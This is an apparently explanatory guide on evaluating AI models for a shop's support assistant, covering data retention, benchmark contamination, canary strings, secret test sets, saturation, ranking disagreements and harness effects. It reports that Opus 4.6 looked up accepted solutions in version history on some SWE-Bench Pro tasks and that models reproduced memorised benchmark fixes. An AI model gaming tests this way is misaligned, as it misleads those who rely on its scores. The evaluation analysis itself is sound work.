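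Some customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. Some features aren't eligible, including OpenAI's hosted evaluation service. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing.

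The terms can also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from these models for at least 30 days by default, even when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* dates the rule from June 9, 2026 and explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff can read the stored text only through a controlled process, for example after a flag. Opus 5.5 isn't on the list, so a company with a zero-retention agreement could test it without leaving a copy of its tasks, while a test of Fable 5.2 would normally leave one.

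That may change soon. Anthropic is temporarily offering zero retention on Fable to eligible customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI is developing a similar system.

### What a contract can't do

A contract gives the shop a right to complain, but no way to inspect the training data. Anthropic's terms let the company disclose customer data when a law or court requires it, and change the terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. The terms cap Anthropic's liability for most breaches at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. If model A came from Anthropic, the shop would pay $9,600 a year, so it could recover at most that amount even if it proved that Anthropic had trained on its tasks.

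The shop's obligations are heavier. It promises that it has the right to submit everything it sends, and it must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims about that material. The cap doesn't apply to this duty. If a customer objects to finding a home address in a test set, the shop is therefore mostly responsible for dealing with the complaint.

A contract with the model's developer also does not bind other companies. OpenAI warns that data sent to external tool servers falls under those companies' own policies. The shop is probably at greater risk from routes like this than from deliberate training on API traffic. A developer would gain very little from 200 support requests, and breaking its promise to all its business customers would be expensive.

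### Removing personal data

The engineers should replace personal data in the requests with invented details. The replacements have to be consistent, since a dispute may depend on one customer having placed three orders in a week. They also have to preserve whatever made the request hard. If a parcel went astray because the customer misspelled the street, a correctly spelled invented address removes the cause of the dispute.

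If the rules forbid using even edited records, a team can generate the whole set. NVIDIA's *How to Build Privacy-Preserving Evaluation Benchmarks with Synthetic Data* does this for nurses' notes in an emergency department. A program picks an urgency level, a medical scenario, a patient's age and sex, and a writing style. One model writes the note, another scores it for plausibility and difficulty, and the team filters out weak notes. The models under test then classify each note by urgency.

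The test uses no patient records, but each correct answer is only the level the program told the first model to portray. The test shows whether one model can recognise what another was asked to depict, which may be easier than reading a real nurse's hurried note. NVIDIA, which sells the tools, doesn't compare the results with results on real notes. An organisation that can lawfully edit its own records will usually learn more by testing on those.

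### Limiting access during a test

Even after engineers restore the order database to its earlier state, the assistant may be able to find the answer elsewhere. The engineers can also turn off web access and limit ticket searches to tickets that staff closed before the customer wrote. In a coding task, they can delete the version history after the starting point. If web search is part of the job, they can record every page the assistant opens and read the list afterwards.

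A team can also protect its tasks by choosing where a model runs. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on servers run by Fireworks "for data security". It first checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well on Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI ran only 100 randomly chosen problems instead of the usual 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

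### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a random sequence that appears nowhere else, such as 32 characters drawn from 0 to 9 and a to f. A team puts it in every file of the set, and later gives a new model the first 16 characters and asks for the rest. The odds of guessing them are about 1 in 18 quintillion, so a model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on one of the files. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't trained on the tasks, because models don't memorise all their training data, and whoever copied a task may have left the marker out.

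Giving each recipient a different marker also shows which copy leaked. If the labelling contractor's file ends in one string and the monitoring service's in another, the string a model reproduces identifies the source. Markers in files aren't sent with the prompts, but the invented details that replace personal data are, so they can also reveal a leak. For example, a dispute might mention "Tarnwick Parcels", a carrier the engineers made up. If a future model correctly describes Tarnwick's claims procedure, it has been exposed to the shop's tasks.

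### Fresh tasks

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If A's cutoff is in January and B's is in May, the shop should draw its tasks from June onwards. Tasks from March could favour B, whose training data might include news of a courier strike that month. Fresh tasks matter most for teams that work on public code, because the answers to old tasks may already be online. Many of June's requests will resemble January's, but so will many of the requests the assistant receives in use.

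*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that tests models on each set of questions only once. The idea comes from the one-time pad, a cipher whose key must never be reused. Every six months, ArxivRoll turns passages from newly posted research papers into multiple-choice questions in which a model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill a gap or choose the passage that comes next. After the round of testing, the researchers publish the questions so that outsiders can check the work.

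They built the computer-science questions 32 times from the same papers, and one small Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point. The ranking of models also correlated fairly well with Chatbot Arena's, at 0.61 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Nobody has to put a paper's sentences in order for work, so the questions themselves are no use to the shop. But it can follow the same cycle by retiring each sealed set after one use, as the procedure for the 200 tasks already requires. It should then run the current model on the new tasks too, because spring and autumn scores on different tasks aren't comparable.

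### Looking for signs of a leak

The easiest way to check whether a model has seen the answers is to remove the information it needs to work them out. The engineers can turn off the order database and run the refund tasks again. A model that still gives the right amount has either guessed or seen the answer. The engineers can also change a fact, such as the delivery date, and see if the model still gives the old answer. For agents, the best evidence is in the transcripts, which show whether the agent opened a file or ticket containing the solution.

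A model that has trained on the tasks should also do worse on new tasks of the same kind. Liang and colleagues measure this with a "rugged score". For one pair of tests, it is the gap between the public and private scores divided by their average. A model with 80 percent on the public test and 60 percent on the private one gets 20/70, or 0.29. The private test may be harder, so a model's rugged score is useful only when compared with those of other models on the same two tests.

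The shop can make the same comparison with old and new tasks. Suppose B led A by 5.5 points on the original 200 tasks and trails by one point on 200 fresh ones. Each lead has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the 6.5-point swing has a standard error of about 5.1 and could easily be luck. The comparison would reliably detect only swings of about 14 points or more. The winner's curse and tuning on the old tasks can also produce a drop without a leak.

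### FrontierMath and the price of secrecy

When tasks are kept secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. FrontierMath is the best-known case where that trust failed. It has several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher in the field hours to solve. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and in December OpenAI reported a record score on it for its new model o3.

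In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to OpenAI's role in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

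Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed confidentiality agreements and that most believed only Epoch AI would use the problems. Epoch AI replied on the forum that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The complaint was about undisclosed access, which took away some of the record's value even if OpenAI kept its word. A developer can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of mathematics to practise.

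Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. Its results pages now mention OpenAI's funding and access. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance.

Withholding 50 of the solutions is a more direct safeguard, but a weak one. Suppose a model solves about 25 percent of the problems. The standard error of the difference between its scores on those 50 problems and on the other 250 would be about 6.7 points, so the scores would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems, so it could in principle work out the answers.

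Secrecy also hid mistakes in FrontierMath, where outsiders could read only 12 of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out on June 12. It addressed errors in 42 percent of problems and kept 338 of the original 350. Publishing tasks doesn't prevent errors, as SWE-Bench Pro showed, but it let Datacurve and OpenAI audit that benchmark's public tasks without its owner's help.

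Outsiders also cannot repeat the results. OpenAI and Epoch AI separately tested o3 on FrontierMath, and their scores differed. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). People without access to the problems cannot find out which of these explains the difference.

Within a company, colleagues can take the place of outsiders. If someone from another team reads 20 random tasks with their answers, they will almost certainly find a fault if a third of the set is faulty. If only a tenth is, there is a 12 percent chance they will miss every fault. Whoever holds the sealed set should have no stake in which model is chosen, which rules out a consultant who earns a commission on model B and an engineer who spent the spring arguing for model A.

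### When a test stops separating models

Secrecy can keep a test honest without keeping it useful. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked for causes in 60 text benchmarks. They measured saturation with an index:

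index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that gap

An index near 1 means that chance could easily account for the gap between first and fifth place. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. These included 42.9 percent of the benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, although the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated.

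The index depends heavily on its use of the square root of the number of questions, which is meant to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. It treats a test of 14,042 questions like one of about 118. If the top five models on such a test ranged from 80 down to 77 percent, the index would be 0.73, or highly saturated. With the full number of questions, it would be almost zero. When the full number was used, only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five categories, though their order stayed similar. Because the formula includes test size, some of the link between size and saturation is built in.

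Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to delay it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would have happened by chance about 6 percent of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about whether secrecy delays saturation.

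The study is even weaker evidence about a company's own set. It included only benchmarks with published scores, so developers could compete on the private ones as well, and Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of work towards a fixed target bring the scores closer together. No developer is trying to raise its score on the shop's 200 tasks, so only the shop's engineers can make them less useful in that way.

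Even if the engineers keep the tasks secret, the shop's set can saturate as models improve. If next year's candidates solve 196 and 194 of the 200 tasks, the scores may be accurate and still not help the shop choose between them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news when it means that models have mastered the work. In that case the shop can buy the cheaper model.

If customers still complain about disputes, the tasks have become too easy and the shop needs harder ones. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which is a modest argument for asking experienced staff to write some. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. The shop might replace a task with a recent, harder request once every candidate has passed it in three comparisons in a row. It would then have to report the new solve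 rate separately from the old one, because a set that keeps only the hard requests no longer matches the shop's traffic.

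## When public rankings and private results disagree

The shop's engineers will probably pick their candidates from a public ranking, and may then find that the models rank differently on their own 200 tasks. Scale AI's coding results also show a different order on public and private tasks. It runs models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and on 276 private tasks taken from the code of 18 start-ups. The same five models lead both its public table and its private one, which Morph copied in September 2026.

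| Model | 731 public tasks | 276 private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% ± 3.6 | 32.2% ± 5.7 |

### Measuring the disagreement

Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), measures how well two rankings agree. It is based on whether both rankings put the same model ahead in each pair.

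τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Five models form ten pairs. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks last on both lists, so the seven pairs that include either model are in the same order. The three pairs among GPT-5.4, Muse Spark and Opus 4.6 are all reversed. So τ is (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4, and a pair picked at random has a 70 percent chance of being in the same order on both lists.

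With only five models, a τ of 0.4 is weak evidence that the rankings are related. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 29 of those agree with the public order at least this well, so an unrelated ranking would match it this closely 24 percent of the time.

A buyer also cares more about the top of the list than the bottom, while τ counts every swap equally. A team that chose the public leader, Muse Spark 1.1, would have got the private leader too, with no loss. If it had ruled out Meta's models and chosen the next best public scorer, GPT-5.4, it would have scored 3.7 points lower on the private tasks than with Opus 4.6. This loss is worth calculating alongside τ.

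Some reordering is due to chance. Suppose the public ranking is exactly right for the shop's work, and five models would solve 78, 76, 74, 72 and 70 percent of its requests. On 200 tasks, the standard error of one model's lead over another is about 3.6 points, so any two neighbouring models will swap places 29 percent of the time. On average, 1.7 of the ten pairs will be reversed, which gives a τ of about 0.67. If each model is only one point ahead of the next, three pairs will be reversed on average and τ will be about 0.4. The engineers could easily get that result and wrongly blame the public ranking.

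### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, was for a time the standard public ranking for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company would stop reporting scores on it. The article's figure of 59.4 percent faulty tasks applies to a much smaller group of tasks, though people often quote it as the share for the whole benchmark.

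OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks, or 27.6 percent of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features the description never mentioned. For example, one task in the mathematics library SymPy came from a code change that fixed three problems. Its description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three.

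Nobody audited the other 362 tasks in this way, so 16.4 percent is a minimum. It already exceeds the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated earlier.

OpenAI considers 82 of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible. A model that solved only the others would score 83.6 percent. Morph lists a score of 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, as reported by Anthropic. At that score, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 on the original tests. It may have guessed some of the missing details or learned them in training.

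OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and varied its prompts to elicit what each model had learned about the task. All three models reproduced the text of some tasks or their fixes word for word. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

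Contamination changes a ranking only if some models gain more from it than others. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised, so its evidence shows that the scores are too high but not which models are ranked wrongly. OpenAI also had something to gain from dropping the benchmark, since its GPT-5.2 scored 80.0 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 80.9 percent. But OpenAI's evidence is as damaging to its own model as to its rivals' models.

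### Code that the models have not seen

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to avoid testing models on tasks they had trained on. The public tasks come from projects whose licences make commercial reuse legally awkward, which Scale hopes will keep developers from training on them. Scale bought the code for the private tasks from start-ups, so it should not appear in training data collected from the internet.

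All five leading models do worse on the private tasks, by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Scale takes such drops as a sign that private code gives a more realistic measure of how models handle unfamiliar work. That may be right, but start-up code could also be harder, with less documentation and odder conventions. Scale's third set, 858 unpublished tasks from public projects similar to those in the public set, could help separate the two explanations. If models did as well on these as on the public tasks, the lower scores on the start-ups' tasks would probably reflect the code itself. Scale is keeping this set for later checks and does not plan to put its results on the leaderboards.

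GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 changed places because their scores fell by different amounts on the private tasks, 15.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 for Opus 4.6. Scale ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. By that rule, the top three models on the public tasks tie for first, as do the top four on the private tasks, so the private results can't establish a new order among the leaders.

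The disagreement between the two sets may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public tasks and trails it by 3.7 on the private ones, a swing of 10.9 points. Treating the four scores as separate samples, the standard error of the swing is about 5 points, so chance alone would produce one this large about 3 percent of the time. That would be significant if someone had picked this pair in advance, but it is the most striking of ten pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the figure to 28 percent. The swing is only a reason for a team with private code to test both models.

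According to Scale's notes on an early version of the leaderboard, the stated intervals come from the ordinary formula for a share of tasks passed. For Muse Spark 1.1's public score, that formula gives ±3.5 points, but the table shows ±3.1. For GPT-5.2, it gives ±3.3, but the table shows ±2.15. These differences don't affect the conclusions above, but they could matter to anyone comparing models a few points apart.

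The drops look much larger further down the lists. In Morph's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 falls from 42.7 percent on the public tasks to 9.1 percent on the private ones, but most of that fall comes from comparing runs with different limits. The 9.1 percent is from Scale AI's 2025 paper, which limited models to 50 steps per task, while the 42.7 percent is from a run with up to 250 steps and no cap on cost. When Scale ran Sonnet 4 on the public tasks with 50 steps and a $2 limit, it scored 17.6 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about 8.5 points, not 33.6. Morph's figures for GPT-5 have the same problem, and also seem to compare a high-effort run on the public tasks with a medium-effort run on the private ones.

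The 2025 paper allows a fairer comparison of six configurations.

| Configuration | Public tasks, limited budget | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Of the 15 pairs, 12 are in the same order on both lists and three are reversed, so τ is 0.6. In each reversed pair, the two private scores are less than three points apart, which is well within the error for 276 tasks. The true order could therefore be the same on both kinds of code.

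### Choosing the best of many variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so memorised answers matter less there. The ranking's weaknesses come from who gets to enter models and how often.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers from Cohere and several universities examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They found that the Arena let some developers test several unreleased variants of a model at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private variants from university laboratories.

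Cohere then tried the method itself. It submitted two identical copies of its small model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap can easily arise by chance, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The winner's curse gives a rough idea of how much luck could have helped Meta. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of about 11 points, the best would score about 22 points too high on average, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent against an equal model. The paper's simulations assume that the variants differ in quality, and the resulting gains are larger but inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

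A gain from luck fades if the published model keeps collecting votes, while a gain from a real difference between variants persists but reflects what Arena visitors like, which may not be what the shop's customers need. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that models can become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Cohere's researchers measured that kind of fitting by training versions of a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its performance on other tasks barely benefited. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore climb this ranking without making a better support assistant. Access to the data was very uneven. Google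 and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

The Arena also shows some models far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. The Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. The Bradley–Terry scores behind the ranking depend on chains of comparisons linking every model to every other, so removing models makes some positions less reliable.

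Cohere competes on the Arena, and its researchers disclose in the paper that they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of their models too rarely. The Arena's organisers disputed the findings and said every developer was welcome to submit more models for testing. That would make the contest fairer between developers, but the published scores would still be the best of several tries. The paper's main proposals would address this by requiring developers to publish the score of every variant they test and limiting each developer to about three variants at a time.

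### The prompt, the tools and the budget

Changing the harness, the instructions or the limits can change how models rank, even if the tasks and the grading stay the same.

The ranking of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 on SWE-Bench Pro changed with the budget Scale gave them. With at most 50 steps and $2 per task, GPT-5 scored 25.9 percent and Sonnet 4 scored 17.6 percent. With 250 steps and no cost limit, GPT-5 scored 41.8 percent and Sonnet 4 moved just ahead with 42.7 percent. Sonnet 4's failures in the limited runs fit this pattern, since more than half ended without the model submitting any code, often because it had filled its context with files or was stuck repeating the same actions. These scores would give a company good reason to prefer GPT-5 if it caps spending per task, but not if it lets agents run for hours.

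The amount of detail in the prompt also matters. When Scale removed the requirements and function names from SWE-Bench Pro's prompts and left only the problem description, GPT-5 fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Opus 4.1 from 22.7 to 8.2, shrinking GPT-5's lead from 3.2 points to 0.2. Some correct solutions failed in the shorter version because the tests expected particular names, so the drop reflects both harder tasks and unfair grading. But developers rarely write out all their requirements, and the public ranking covers only tasks with full requirements.

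Developers also report scores from their own harnesses. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4 percent in OpenAI's harness and 41.0 percent in Scale's. Morph lists self-reported scores in a separate table, which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 89.9 percent. That score isn't comparable to the 61.5 percent at the top of Scale's list.

Scale's list also mixes harnesses. It marks its top five public rows as runs in mini-swe-agent, a newer harness than the one it used for most of the rest. According to Morph, only the top four rows on the private list have that mark, so part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.9-point drop may come from a change of harness. In March 2026, a user reported that Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, had looked up the accepted solution in the version history on 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The older harness hid the history from the list of files. Mini-swe-agent's developers closed the report within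 a week, but Scale hasn't published which version of mini-swe-agent produced each score.

On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Both results are valid. The lower score is more relevant to a company that plans to use the model as it comes, though one that can build a similar setup for its own work may care more about the higher score.

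Sometimes the harness makes little difference to how models rank. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests how well models answer questions about a large body of code. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 36.3 in mini-swe-agent, while Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in mini-swe-agent. Each model did better in its own developer's harness, but GPT-5.4 led by 7.5 points when each model used that harness and by 6.3 when both used mini-swe-agent.

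When two models are close, the harness can decide which one scores higher. Morph describes a test by imec, a Belgian research centre, that ran two downloadable models on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32. GLM won by 33 to 31 in Codex and by 32 to 28 in the Pi harness. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out luck. The harness made a clearer difference to computing time, with GLM using about half as much in Codex as in Claude Code.

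One remedy is to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this with Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line and no specialised tools. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it covers only work done through a command line. The shop's assistant has an order database and a refund tool, and a model that is excellent with a command line may use those tools poorly.

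### Where the public order held up

Public rankings often stay the same on a different test when the gaps between models are large. Morph lists eight models with self-reported scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
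| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 80.6% | 55.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% |

All eight models score 15 to 26 points lower on Pro, but the same four lead in the same order. Of the 28 pairs of models, 23 are in the same order on both benchmarks, four are reversed and one is tied on Verified, so Kendall's τ is 0.68. All four reversals are between models that scored within 0.4 points (two tasks) of each other on Verified. Despite its contaminated tasks and faulty tests, Verified still separated strong models from weaker ones, although its scores were much too high and its order was useless for models with nearly equal scores.

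Recht and colleagues had already found the same pattern when they rebuilt ImageNet. In both comparisons, the second test resembled the first, which limits what a buyer can conclude from them. The eight models were tested on two sets of public programming tasks, and all the scores came from their developers.

Meta's Harvest set differs more from the public benchmarks, since nearly half its tasks are in Hack, Meta's own language. Scale's public list puts GPT-5.4 13 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on Harvest those two and Opus 4.6 scored within about a point of one another. A 13-point gap would probably have shown up even on Harvest's 132 tasks, so Meta would have learned little about these three models from Scale's list. SWE-bench Verified came closer to the Harvest result, with Opus 4.6 at 80.8 percent and Gemini at 80.6. That single agreement doesn't make it the better guide, and the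 harnesses also differed.

Models rank differently on different kinds of work, even when the code is similar. Muse Spark was 3.1 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, which require writing code. On SWE Atlas, which requires explaining code, Muse Spark scored 24.2 and Opus at least 30. A team that wanted an assistant to help new engineers understand an old system would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on SWE-Bench Pro, the better-known ranking.

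### Drawing up a shortlist

Of the 11 models Scale has run on both sets, the same five lead the public and private lists. This is the most useful result for a buyer, because a team that tested only the public top five would have missed none of the private top five. Those five lead both lists partly because they are newer than most of the others and Scale ran them in a newer harness. Still, the result fits the other comparisons, where public rankings were roughly right but often got models' exact positions wrong.

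The shortlist should therefore include models ranked well below first place. The swing between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 was 10.9 points, so a cheap model eight or ten points behind the leader may still be worth testing. A model that trails by 40 points can be left out. GPT-4o scored 4.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 3.6 percent on the private ones, too low for any plausible reordering to make it a contender.

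The ranking should also test work like the buyer's own. The shop should prefer a test of customer service with tools, such as the retail tasks in τ-bench, to any coding benchmark. If two such rankings disagree about a model, the engineers can include it and judge it by its results on their own tasks.

Public lists are often out of date or incomplete. In November 2026, Morph found no SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-6 Astra in either Scale's table or the self-reported one. GPT-5.4, second on Scale's public list, had been unavailable in Codex since the end of August. Scores reported for the same benchmark may also come from different tasks, since SWE-Bench Pro now downloads by default as its second version, with 642 tasks instead of the original 731. A strong new model with no public score belongs on the shortlist if its price is acceptable.

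Three or four candidates are usually enough, since each extra one adds to the winner's curse and to the engineers' work.

A public ranking can also help the engineers find mistakes in their own evaluation. Suppose a model near the top of every relevant public list comes last of four on the shop's tasks, 15 points behind the others. The model may really be worse at those tasks, but the engineers should read 20 of its failures before rejecting it. They may find that the harness cut its replies short, that the model called the refund tool in a format the software didn't accept, or that the grader marked down a correct answer for its wording. If the failures are real mistakes on real requests, the shop should go by its own results.

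## From evaluation score to results in use

On the shop's 200 tasks, model B's failures would cost $64.50 less per 100 requests than model A's. The engineers calculated this from stored requests, their own graders' marks and guessed prices. The shop's actual savings with customers using B depend on how closely the test resembles actual use.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users care about. The idea comes from psychology, where a researcher who gives people an intelligence test has to argue that the answers reflect intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a held-out score by itself shows only how well a model would do on more tasks from the same source with the same marking. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions. Their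 method for handling these assumptions has four steps, which the shop could follow like this.

1. *State the conclusion.* "Next month, failed requests will cost us less with B than with A."
2. *List the assumptions behind it.* Next month's requests resemble the 200 tasks, customers are satisfied with the replies that the graders pass, and the guessed prices are roughly right.
3. *Look for evidence for and against each one.*
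4. *Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.* If all 200 tasks came from the website's contact form, the conclusion doesn't cover customers who telephone.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a benchmark for weather forecasts. A government can use it to choose a forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. The model with the smallest average error might still miss the rare storms that call for an evacuation. The shop addressed the same problem by weighting a failed dispute 30 times as heavily as a failed order-status reply.

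### Passing the test and being good enough

The grader is often the least reliable part of an evaluation. Program tests show that code works, but a project's maintainers also have to be willing to merge it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each one.

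The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was still about 24 points below the test score on average, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. The 68 percent figure has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true figure were 7 points lower or higher, the gap would be about 20 or 27 points, respectively.

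Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, but its patches had passed the tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so a team that relied on the tests would have seen little difference between the two models.

The study has limits, most of which METR points out. The models had one attempt and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to a reviewer. The newest model, Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. METR argues only against reading a score of 60 percent to mean that a model can resolve 60 percent of real problems, not against using benchmarks to compare models.

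The shop can run a small version of this study. Staff would read 60 replies that the graders passed, 30 from each model, with the models' names hidden, and mark those they would send unchanged. If they would send 27 of A's and only 18 of B's, the graders are missing something that favours A.

A test can also be too similar to the data used to train the system. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless text to train classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to trick an assistant into ignoring its instructions. One classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, meaning it had a 99.7 percent chance of scoring a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time during training and tested on that dataset, the classifier's AUC was 0.912.

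Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. The shop isn't training a model, but its engineers write instructions while looking at particular requests, so the instructions could have the same weakness. The engineers could check by writing instructions from disputes about three couriers and testing them on disputes about a fourth. Scores should drop less than Fomin's did, since a new courier is a smaller change than a new dataset.

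### GitHub's filter for false alarms

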